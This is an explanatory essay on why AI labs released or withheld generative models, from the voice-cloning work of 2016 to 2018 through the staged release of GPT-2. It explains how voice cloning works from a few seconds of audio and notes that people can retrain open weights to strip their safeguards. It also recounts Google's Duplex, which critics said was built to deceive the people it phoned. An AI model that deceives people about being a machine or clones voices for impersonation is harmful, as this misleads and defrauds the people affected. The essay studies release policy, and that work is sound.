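# Why AI labs called some generative models dangerous and released others, 2016 to 2026

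## What labs could release, and the explanations to be tested

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, pictures, sound or video. Between 2016 and 2026, the companies and research groups that built these models had to decide how much of each one to release. They withheld some that they considered too easy to misuse and put others on the internet with little or no warning.

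Meta withheld one generative model and released another within about a month. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a speaker from a two-second recording, but did not release the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse", as it wrote in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). In July it offered Llama 2, a text generator, as a free download for research and business. In its announcement of Llama 2 (2023), Meta argued that openness was safer because many outside developers would find and fix problems quickly. But people can use a text generator for fraud and propaganda too, so it is not obvious why Meta withheld only the voice model.

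### Models and weights

A generative model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training. They hide part of an example, have the model guess it, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeat the process an enormous number of times.

For a text generator, the hidden piece is usually the next word. LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, predicts the next word in a sequence, adds it and repeats, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). For Voicebox, the hidden piece was a stretch of speech, which the model had to fill in from the surrounding audio and a transcript.

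The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a large group of experts, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the trained weights avoids that expense and can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) distinguished between a file of model weights as information, which people can inspect and copy, and as a tool, which does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore share a model either by giving away the file or by keeping it on its own servers and allowing people limited remote use of the tool.

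### From a paper to open weights

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, developed the standard classification of the choices between those two. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. The last column below adds what a developer can still undo at each level.

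| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with a paper and chosen samples | Imagen, Google's image generator | Nobody outside has the model, but a published paper stays public |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time, often in larger and larger versions | GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator | Only the parts still to come |
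| Hosted access | A web page or chat window | Midjourney, an image generator | Any account or function, or the whole service |
| API access | A channel through which users' own software sends requests to the model | GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2 | The same as for hosted access |
| Downloadable | The weights | OPT-175B, a text generator from Meta | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, a text generator from the volunteer group EleutherAI | Nothing that people have already copied |

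Some of these levels are less clear-cut than they look in the table. "Fully closed" covers both systems whose existence is secret and systems that their developers have publicised. Voicebox is of the second kind, since Meta shared a paper and audio samples but no way to use the model. Samples show only what the developer chooses. Solaiman mentions image generators whose published examples showed animals and human silhouettes but no recognisable people.

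Staged release is better understood as a timetable than as a level. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and by the end anyone could download all of them. A developer can also vet applicants at any level, so "downloadable" may mean that anyone can download the model or that only a few hundred approved academics can.

Later writers have divided the scale differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels, including one for services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay with the developer. It places BLOOM, a text generator that Solaiman counted as fully open, one level lower because BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses. It uses "open-weight" rather than "open source" for models like Llama because Meta publishes neither the training data nor the training code and attaches conditions to the licence.

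A model's place on this scale is a poor guide to who can use it in practice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. A model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. This matters for comparing voice with text because speech models can be very small. Microsoft's VibeVoice-TTS, published in August 2025, has 1.5 billion weights. Putting a model online is formally the same release decision whether the model is large or small, but far more people can use a small one. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that a simple interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use even a closed model.

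### What a developer can undo

A developer that keeps the weights can still restrict or withdraw a model after release. It can close accounts, and it can tighten a filter or remove a function for every user at once. In 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, another of its text generators, within three days, after members of the public pointed to risks such as disinformation.

Once the weights are out, this stops working. Shevlane argues that a developer cannot revoke information it has shared, and that recipients can pass it on. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it. The developer cannot make people who prefer the old version switch to a repaired one, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

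A withdrawal can be partial, as with Microsoft's VibeVoice-TTS. The company published the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later, after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page. In 2026 the same page still linked to the model's weights.

Restrictions on who can download a model have a poor record. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta responded with takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

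Holding back one component does not work well either, because it does not separate the good uses from the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane objects that the model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without limits.

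Publishing a paper is also irreversible. Solaiman lists technical papers and training code among the components that help others replicate a model, and notes that developers sometimes withhold them because of concerns about misuse. Meta gave up control of Voicebox's method by describing it in a paper, but kept the weights. How much protection that left depended on how hard it was for others to build the same model.

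A lab can always open a model later but can hardly ever undo that, so a lab that is merely unsure has good reason to start near the closed end. An early restriction alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the lab thought the model especially dangerous.

### Hazard framing, stated reasons and motives

Hazard framing is a developer's public statement that a model's capability is dangerous enough to affect the release decision, meaning the choice of what outsiders get. On its VibeVoice page, a few lines below the download links, Microsoft warns that people can use synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud. This warning is a risk notice, but it would have been hazard framing if Microsoft had given it as the reason for holding the models back. A lab that withholds a model without giving a reason is not using hazard framing either.

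Meta presented Voicebox as a hazard on its research blog. Its newsroom announcement (2023), written for a wider public, mentions neither misuse nor the decision to withhold the model, and focuses on uses such as reading messages aloud to visually impaired people in their friends' voices. Someone collecting labs' warnings could therefore classify Voicebox differently depending on which page they read.

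Some warnings are also more specific than others. The Independent observed that Meta did not point to particular harms when it withheld Voicebox. OpenAI had been more specific about GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own account of that release, lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Researchers can look for those harms, but they cannot check a warning that mentions only misuse.

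Outsiders can read a lab's stated reason for a decision and observe the decision itself, but they must infer the motive. Solaiman writes that developers may withhold the components needed for replication "for competition, IP, and misuse reasons" (IP is intellectual property), and each of these reasons leads to the same decision. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, and Shevlane thinks the company had partly commercial motives and was also worried about mass-produced disinformation. Both can be true, in which case asking for the "real" reason is a mistake. A more tractable question is which changes in circumstances changed what labs released.

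### Three explanations and how they could fail

If warnings tracked recorded misuse, labs should have restricted the most abused capabilities first, tightened access after cases came to light, and loosened it when a search turned up little misuse. A restriction that came before any known abuse would count against this explanation, as would a heavily abused capability that stayed freely available for years.

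The idea that labs responded to the misuse they expected may well describe what people at the labs were thinking, but it fits almost any restriction, since somebody can always imagine an abuse. GPT-2 shows why it should be kept separate from the idea that labs responded to recorded misuse. OpenAI withheld the larger models because it feared misuse, and later cited "minimal evidence of misuse" among its reasons for publishing them. The record of misuse could help to explain the later release, but not the original restriction.

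The records are also biased, because a developer can monitor what people do through its API but not what they do with weights on their own computers. The most open models may therefore have the fewest recorded abuses. A restriction that works will also leave few cases on record, so it can look needless. For release decisions, a better measure than the raw number of abuses is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A release may add almost no risk when similar tools are widely available, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small additions can accumulate into a large one.

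One possible explanation is that labs were responding to media salience, the amount of public and press attention a danger was getting at the time. If so, restrictions should cluster around elections and peaks in news coverage, and loosen when attention moved on. Elections are a useful test because their dates usually don't depend on progress in AI. Strict rules introduced in a quiet month would be evidence against this explanation, as would an open release during a scare.

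A lab that calls its own model dangerous makes news by doing so, so only attention that came before the lab's decision can have caused it. Even that earlier attention may have influenced the lab by informing it rather than through bad publicity. Galactica's critics did both, bringing Meta bad publicity and telling it something about what the model would produce.

The last of the main explanations is modality, the kind of output a model produces. If modality drove the decisions, a lab should have treated its voice, image and text models differently at the same time. Comparing decisions within one lab is useful because much else stays the same, including the management, the legal department and the state of the news. A lab that applied the same rules to all its generators would be a counterexample. Meta's 2023 decisions on Voicebox and Llama 2 fit the modality explanation but don't establish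 it, because the two models differed in more than their output.

Such differences are reasonable to expect. Solaiman holds that developers have to analyse threats separately for each modality, and a cloned voice can deceive a victim's relatives in a way that an essay cannot. But "voice" may be too broad a category, because voice cloning imitates a particular person from a recording, while many speech products offer only preset voices chosen by the developer. If labs sold preset voices without restriction but restricted cloning, and allowed invented faces in pictures but blocked real ones, then they were protecting likeness, meaning the recognisable face or voice of a real person, and modality only roughly indicated where likeness was at risk.

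### Rival explanations

Several less flattering or simply duller explanations compete with these.

The obvious explanation is commercial value. A lab may keep what it can sell and release what helps it against competitors. If so, restrictions should depend on revenue and competition, regardless of the danger. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models to compete with Chinese companies, on the day Meta released such a model, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Two months later Meta published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, but wanted to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Either caution or profit could lead a lab to hold back its strongest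 model. Both could also explain the pattern in Solaiman's survey, in which language models with fewer than six billion weights tended towards openness and the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed.

How easily others can copy a model could matter more than danger or profit in a lab's decision to release it. Withholding a model protects nobody once another group has published an equivalent. If this explanation is right, labs should release models soon after good substitutes appear and withhold them longest where they have a clear technical lead.

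If legal liability over likeness drove labs' decisions, they would restrict real people's faces and voices even where nobody had recorded any abuse. The likeness version of the modality explanation predicts similar restrictions. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the rules changed when the law did, or differed between countries.

The final explanation is that release decisions depend on a lab's staff and culture. Solaiman regards personal values about openness as a large factor in these decisions, and found that the most prominent fully open systems came from organisations founded on openness, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, the research community that built BLOOM. If this explanation is right, a lab's release habits should be the same for voice, image and text models, and should change when the people in charge leave.

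## Speech synthesis and voice cloning from 2016 to 2018

In 2016 the most natural-sounding speech synthesizer needed about a day of recordings of one person to speak in that person's voice. By the middle of 2018 researchers at Google could make a recognisable imitation of a voice from five seconds of audio. Between those dates, the software company Adobe, the Chinese search company Baidu and a Montreal start-up called Lyrebird also showed systems. None of these developers released the weights of a cloning model. Only Lyrebird cited the danger of voice cloning when arguing about what to release, and it gave that danger as one reason to release more.

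### How cloning came to need less audio

Before 2016, most speech synthesizers either stitched together snippets of recorded speech or computed sound from a simplified description of the human voice, and the computed speech tended to sound muffled. In September 2016 DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google, presented WaveNet, a neural network that produces the sound wave directly. A digital recording of speech is a series of numbers, at least 16,000 for each second. WaveNet predicts each number from the ones before it, much as a text generator predicts words, and can also use extra input, such as the text or the identity of the speaker (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, *WaveNet*, 2016).

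DeepMind's American English voice came from 24.6 hours of recordings by one professional speaker. Listeners rated it 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for real recordings. The improvement was large but of little use to an impersonator, because few people other than broadcasters and audiobook narrators have that many hours of clean recorded speech available.

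Researchers needed less audio of each person once they stopped training a separate model for each voice. Van den Oord and colleagues also trained a single WaveNet on 109 people, with about 24 minutes of speech from each and an extra input identifying the speaker. It had no text to read, so it produced babble, but it could do this in any of the 109 voices, and it reproduced the sounds of the speakers' breathing and mouth movements. It also made better predictions than a network trained on one speaker, apparently because much of what it learned from one person's speech helped it with everybody else's.

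Baidu built on this in May 2017 with *Deep Voice 2* (Arık, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), which gave each speaker an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the model's weights. All speakers share the weights, which capture how people in general turn text into speech, while the embedding captures how one person differs, for example in pitch, pace and accent. The model learned hundreds of voices from less than half an hour of speech each. However, it could speak only in voices from its training data, so imitating a new person required finding a new embedding.

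In February 2018 another Baidu team compared ways to do that in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The team started from a model trained on 820 hours of speech by 2,484 people. The model used one set of weights for all speakers and a separate embedding, a list of numbers, for each speaker. Two methods, both called speaker adaptation, fitted the model to a few transcribed clips of a new speaker. One kept the shared weights fixed and searched for the embedding that best reproduced the clips, which took about eight hours on one graphics processor. The other adjusted both the weights and the embedding. It took at most five minutes but required storing about 25 million numbers for each new voice, and with very few clips the model easily learned the quirks of the clips instead of the voice.

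The alternative, speaker encoding, uses a second network to compute the speaker's embedding e directly from audio. Arık and colleagues trained this network to predict the embeddings that their model had already learned for its training speakers, using clips of the same people. The second network could then estimate a new speaker's embedding, a list of 512 numbers, in a few seconds and without a transcript.

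Listeners rated the clones from 1 to 4 on whether they sounded like the right person. Two real recordings of the same person scored 3.91, and recordings of different people scored 1.52. Clones made by adjusting the whole model scored 3.16 with ten clips and 2.59 with one. Clones made with the encoder scored 2.85 with ten clips and 2.48 with one. *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (Gent, 2018) reported that the clips were no more than five seconds long, so ten came to less than a minute. But the speech did not sound very natural. The best version scored 3.16 out of 5 for naturalness, and real speech scored 4.66. Arık and colleagues blamed noisy training recordings and suggested that a WaveNet could replace the crude final step that turned the model's output into sound.

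Google's system did use a WaveNet for that step. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, built it from three networks and trained each separately:

1. An encoder turns a recording into an embedding of 256 numbers. Its training task was speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Training pulled together the embeddings of recordings by one person and pushed apart those of different people.
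2. A synthesizer takes text and an embedding, and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment.
3. A WaveNet turns the spectrogram into sound.

To clone a voice, the user runs a few seconds of someone's speech through the encoder and passes the embedding to the synthesizer, without changing any weights. The main advantage of this design is that speaker verification requires neither transcripts nor clean audio, so Google could train the encoder on 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 people. Google trained the synthesizer, which does need transcripts, on only about 1,200 speakers in one version and about 100 in another.

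With five seconds of reference speech from people who were not in the training data, the second version scored 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the 4.49 for real recordings. It scored lower, 3.28 out of 5, for similarity to the target speaker. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67 on that scale, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. The clone therefore sounded more like its target than another person of the same gender would, but listeners could still hear a difference. Increasing the reference speech from two seconds to ten only raised the similarity score from 3.17 to 3.18.

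Training the encoder on more people did help. In tests of the version with more speakers, similarity was 2.23 when the encoder had learned from 1,200 people and 3.03 when it had learned from Google's 18,000. The largest public collection that Jia and colleagues tried, with 8,400 speakers, reached only 2.54. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the paper would therefore have had noticeably worse results until they found comparable recordings. In this period, a developer could publish its full method and still keep a lead because it had data that others lacked.

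### What outsiders could use

The audio requirements in the table are those the developers gave, and the quality of the result varied a great deal.

| System | Announced | Speech needed from the speaker | What outsiders got by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet (DeepMind) | September 2016 | 24.6 hours for the English voice | A paper and samples, then preset voices in Google products |
| VoCo (Adobe) | November 2016 | About 20 minutes | A stage demonstration |
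| Lyrebird | April 2017 | One minute | Samples, then an online service |
| Baidu's cloning system | February 2018 | Under a minute | A paper and samples |
| Google's cloning system | June 2018 | Five seconds | A paper and samples |

The WaveNet paper contained no warning about misuse. DeepMind did not offer the model to the public for a year because the original was too computationally intensive for consumer products, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017). In October 2017, an improved version began supplying the Assistant's American English and Japanese voices. It ran more than 1,000 times faster than the original, according to *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017). In March 2018, Google began to sell WaveNet speech to any developer or business through its cloud service (Slashdot, *Google Launches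 More Realistic Text-To-Speech Service Powered By DeepMind's AI*).

In 2018, Google sold synthetic speech in preset voices but released only a paper and some samples for voice cloning. We would expect this if developers wanted to protect people's voices from imitation but weren't worried about synthetic speech in general. The evidence is weak, though, because WaveNet had had 18 months of engineering by then, while the cloning system was a new research prototype. Google might have treated them the same way if both had been ready to sell.

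### Adobe's VoCo

In November 2016, at its annual conference in San Diego, Adobe demonstrated Project VoCo, an audio editor that let users change what someone said in a recording by typing different words. Zeyu Jin, who presented it, said it needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to build a library of the sounds that person makes, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone's mouth*.

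VoCo drew objections at once. ChannelNews' *First There Was Photoshop, Now Adobe has VoiceShop* cited an expert who feared that it would further undermine trust in journalism and cause trouble for voice-activated security systems. Jin had anticipated some of these concerns. He told ITBusiness.ca that he hoped people would restrain themselves, but that if they were going to misuse it, "we'll have to find a way to protect the feature and detect its use." GXpress' *Now Adobe shows why you can't believe your ears (video)* reported that Adobe was already working on watermarking (hiding a signal in the audio that marks it as edited) and other protections.

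Adobe never sold VoCo, but it does not appear to have ever given danger as the reason. People have since come to remember VoCo as too dangerous to ship. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Has Us Asking* (2024), for example, cites it as an example of ethical software development and says that "Adobe never released it — for good reason." The Adobe blog post that PetaPixel quotes, published after the criticism, defends the technology and points to "several compelling use cases", such as editing voiceovers and podcasts. Jin also described misuse as a problem to solve on the way to a product. Adobe therefore acknowledged the risk at the time but did not present VoCo as dangerous.

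There are other plausible reasons why VoCo never became a product. Adobe showed it at a session for experiments, which the company does not promise to develop. Its lawyers may have worried about liability for forged recordings, or the quality may have been too uneven outside a prepared demonstration. Fear of misuse could also have contributed, and companies do not always publish such reasons. However, Adobe did not permanently rule out imitating voices. In 2023 it demonstrated a dubbing tool that translates a recording while preserving the speaker's voice, which is arguably less risky than letting users type whatever words they like.

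VoCo is weak evidence that labs withheld voice models because of danger. Adobe acknowledged the danger and did not ship the product, but nothing on record connects the two.

### Lyrebird's case for release

Three students from the University of Montréal announced Lyrebird in April 2017 and planned an API that could copy anyone's voice from one minute of audio. According to their website, quoted in Private Internet Access' *Lyrebird.ai is a new site*, the software would compute a "unique key" from the recording and could then generate any speech from that key. The key sounds very much like a speaker embedding. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* reported that the software could produce thousands of sentences per second.

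Unlike Adobe, the founders devoted a page of their website to ethics. They warned that their technology called into question the use of recordings as evidence, including in court, and that it could lead to "misleading diplomats, fraud" and other harms from stolen identities, as quoted in Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice*. They argued that this was a reason to make the technology available to everybody. A forged recording deceives people only if they believe that recordings are hard to forge, and they would soon stop believing that if anyone could copy a voice. By releasing the technology publicly, the founders wrote, "we want to ensure that there will be no such risks."

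Lyrebird cited the danger of its technology as a reason to release it, so we should count warnings and restrictions separately. Meta later made a similar case for releasing Llama 2, but it relied on outside developers, while Lyrebird expected the public to protect itself.

The Verge Today's *Ai voice synthesis copy human speech lyrebird* called the proposed fix "far from adequate", though it found most of the sample voices noticeably robotic. The Next Web (2017) predicted that such software would produce plenty of misleading information that people might believe. A reader commenting on *Forging Voice* (2017), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, imagined collecting voice samples from people who could order a missile strike.

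The argument has two larger problems. First, people can learn that voice cloning exists without having a cloning tool. Adobe's demonstration of VoCo had already made headlines around the world, though nobody outside Adobe could use it. A public service raises awareness somewhat, but it also gives people the means to commit the fraud. Second, knowing about cloning does not enable anyone to recognise a clone. Someone who gets an urgent call from what sounds like a relative may know that voices can be faked and still have no way to check this one in time. If people respond by distrusting all recordings, they will also dismiss genuine ones, which is close to the loss of evidence that the founders had warned about.

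The best argument in Lyrebird's favour is that others were about to build the same thing. Within ten months Baidu described a system that needed about as little audio, and withholding Lyrebird would not have prevented that. If voice cloning was going to spread anyway, there was some benefit in letting people encounter it while the voices still sounded robotic.

Lyrebird released its technology more cautiously than its ethics page suggested. Later in 2017 it opened a service that let people create a digital copy of their own voice from a minute of audio, according to Gent. In January 2018 the company told users that it was introducing the technology "incrementally so that society can adapt to it", according to The Next Web (2018). OpenAI applied the same logic a year later in its staged release of GPT-2.

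All these warnings about voices came before the first reported fraud with a cloned voice, in 2019, so they cannot have been a response to documented misuse of cloning. At most, they drew on experience with older tools. According to Gent, the security researcher Nitesh Saxena had shown in 2014 that freely available voice-morphing software could fool voice authentication systems 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

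### Deepfakes, Duplex and the cloning papers

The first widely reported abuse of this generation of technology involved faces. In late 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces onto other women's bodies. The technology site Motherboard reported on them in December, other users joined in, and the user's name became the general word for such fakes. In early 2018 someone released FakeApp, a desktop program that let people without programming skills make the videos. Reddit closed the main forum for them in February.

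Like voice cloning, the method separates what two people have in common from what distinguishes them. One network learns to compress pictures of either person's face into a short list of numbers that captures features such as expression and the angle of the head. Two more networks, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from the numbers. To make a fake, someone compresses the face in each frame of a video of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's network, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

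The Reddit user built the deepfake software from free, general-purpose tools, including Google's TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks of any kind. No lab had released a deepfake model, so the abuse isn't evidence of a bad release decision by an AI company, and no company could have stopped it by withholding a model. The case shows that abuse can begin with a hobbyist rather than a leading lab. It also counts against the idea that warnings followed recorded misuse, because Adobe and Lyrebird had been warning about synthetic voices for months before the face-swaps appeared.

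Baidu published its cloning paper in the same month that Reddit closed the forum. Arık and colleagues do not mention misuse in the paper, which suggests that press attention alone was not enough to make developers issue warnings. When journalists asked about the system, Baidu talked about restoring the voices of people who could no longer speak and letting an audiobook reader tell bedtime stories in a mother's voice. Outside experts told Gent about the risks. Saxena predicted that people would become more vulnerable to voice fakes because human hearing cannot be upgraded the way banks' security systems can.

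Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, criticised the omission. In *Import AI #83*, an issue of his newsletter, he put the sarcastic line "Don't worry about the omni-use concerns" above his summary of the paper (Clark, 2018). "Omni-use" is his word for technology that people can use for almost any purpose, good or bad. He worried about where such systems were heading rather than about this one, which he thought still sounded "like a troll speaking from the bottom of a well". In the same issue he wrote that the field's habit of publishing everything seemed "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future". His warning was based on a forecast, as was OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2 a year later.

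At Google's annual developer conference in May 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, a system that makes phone calls on a user's behalf. In the recordings, it booked a haircut and called a restaurant. Its speech included hesitations such as "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. The audience applauded, but critics objected that Google had designed the system to deceive the people it called, a concern separate from voice cloning. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying". Within days Google told reporters it would build disclosure into the product, and when it began a limited launch later that year, the software introduced itself as an automated caller.

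People objected to Duplex because it misled them about whether they were speaking to a human. The likeness explanation does not cover this objection, since Duplex did not imitate a real person. The episode is mixed evidence for the media salience explanation. Google clarified its position under heavy press criticism, which suggests that the criticism mattered. But Google had already written on the day of the demonstration that transparency was a key part of the service, so it may have planned some disclosure anyway. The criticism also changed how Duplex introduced itself, but it did not affect whether Google would release it.

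Google's cloning paper followed in June 2018 and does address misuse. Jia and colleagues list benefits, such as helping people who have lost their voice, but note that someone could use the technology for "impersonating someone's voice without their consent". They say that, in line with published principles, they checked that the synthetic voices "can easily be distinguished from real voices". An earlier version of the paper does not list those principles in its references, so this passage may have been added in a revision.

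Jia and colleagues tested the clones with speaker verification software. They registered ten real voices and ten clones of them as if they were twenty different people, then measured how often the software confused them. The equal error rate was 2.86 per cent, measured at the setting where the software wrongly accepts impostors at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. The researchers concluded that the clones resembled their targets, but "not well enough to spoof a real speaker".

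This result offers limited reassurance, because the software had examples of each clone to compare with, which a bank or a relative on the phone would not have. It also depended on the flaws of the 2018 system, so every improvement in cloning would weaken it. Arık and colleagues at Baidu had used similar software to measure quality, treating it as a good sign when the software accepted a clone as the target speaker. Both teams were trying to fool the listener, but only Google's also presented a failure to do so as a safety feature.

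Jia and colleagues did not give misuse as a reason for keeping the model at Google, so their statement is a risk notice like Adobe's. Others used the method even though Google kept the weights. In 2019, a programmer with the username CorentinJ put a free implementation online, called Real-Time Voice Cloning. *Neural Multi-Speaker Voice Cloning for Nepali in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) cites it.

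## The withholding of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, a lab in San Francisco, refused to release GPT-2, a generative model that produced only text, and gave the model's danger as the reason. None of the voice developers had done this.

OpenAI immediately published a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size of the full model, then two larger versions, and released the full model in November. In those nine months, outsiders rebuilt GPT-2, researchers tested how well its output could deceive people, and OpenAI looked for misuse but found no strong evidence of it.

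### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). To keep out junk, OpenAI used only pages linked in Reddit posts that earned at least three "karma", or points for popular posts. GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

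OpenAI did not train GPT-2 for any particular task, but it did well on several standard tests. On one of them, LAMBADA, a model must predict the next word in a long passage. Researchers score such tests by perplexity, for which lower is better. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. The previous record on LAMBADA was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score about 1 to 2. The improvement looks smaller when measured by the share of correct answers, which was 63 per cent for GPT-2, 59 for the previous best system and over 95 for people. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) also reports that GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document. This matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

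The public paid more attention to the text GPT-2 could write from a short opening. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a person supplied two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story. OpenAI wrote that getting a good sample usually took a few tries. On topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time. It did badly on technical topics, repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI chose the published samples by hand, though it considered them fairly representative.

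A success rate of one in two is more useful for some abuses than for others. A propagandist who reads the output and discards the bad half still saves a lot of writing, but someone flooding a website automatically would post a great deal of nonsense.

### The February statement

OpenAI's announcement of 14 February listed four malicious uses that it could "imagine":

- generating misleading news articles
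- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money

The company wrote that GPT-2, together with earlier results on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that technology was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It said people would have to become more sceptical of text online, just as "deep fakes" called for more scepticism about images. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians consider penalties for misusing such systems, as some had already proposed for deepfakes.

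OpenAI quoted an account of political groups using bots, fake accounts and teams of trolls to harass people online. This was the only existing abuse it described, and it involved older tools. The account showed that some people would want a tool that could write abusive messages, but nobody had yet misused GPT-2.

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, but released the small model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

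### Where the policy came from

Before it had GPT-2, OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It quoted this line in the February announcement and said GPT-2 might be the beginning of those concerns.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sets out the reasoning at greater length. Its 26 authors, three of them at OpenAI, developed it from a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision about GPT-2, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019).

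Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change security threats in three ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. It would make new attacks possible, such as impersonating someone with synthetic speech. It would also make attacks more precise and harder to trace. The researchers considered images, text and audio together as means of impersonating people or swaying public opinion, and did not single out text as the most dangerous.

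"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, suggested ways for researchers to be less open. A lab could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, share it only with organisations that met certain standards, or let customers use a system through a central service without seeing how it worked. OpenAI tried the first two with GPT-2 and the third with GPT-3.

But Brundage and colleagues doubted that restricting code would fully work, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it. They thought restrictions could work better against less capable attackers. They also warned that labs might cite misuse when they were really worried about competition, and asked any lab that restricted its work to explain its reasons publicly, which OpenAI did for GPT-2.

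This history supports the idea that release decisions depend on a lab's staff and culture. When OpenAI built GPT-2, its staff included people who had already argued for caution before publishing, and they could apply that caution to the model.

### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the two smallest versions as 117 and 345 million parameters, and later corrected them to 124 and 355 million. The table uses the corrected figures.

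| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Reasons that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found useful applications and no attempts at malicious use |
| November | 1.5 billion | People found its text only slightly more credible, there was no strong evidence of misuse, and the weights would help with detection |

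When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". The February announcement contained no such plan. In it, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The company introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, after critics had complained that there was no date or plan for releasing the rest.

In May OpenAI listed what it had weighed in deciding to publish the second version:

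- how easily different users could produce coherent text with each size of model
- how much work a person still had to do
- how likely others were to build and publish an equivalent, and how soon
- what people were visibly doing with the small model, and what experts thought they might be doing out of sight
- demonstrations of possible abuse, such as a version that wrote product reviews with a chosen star rating
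- demand for beneficial uses
- the views of outside experts

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or give any thresholds, so nobody could have used the list to predict its decision. The list does show that recorded misuse was only one of several considerations and that OpenAI considered substitutes from the start.

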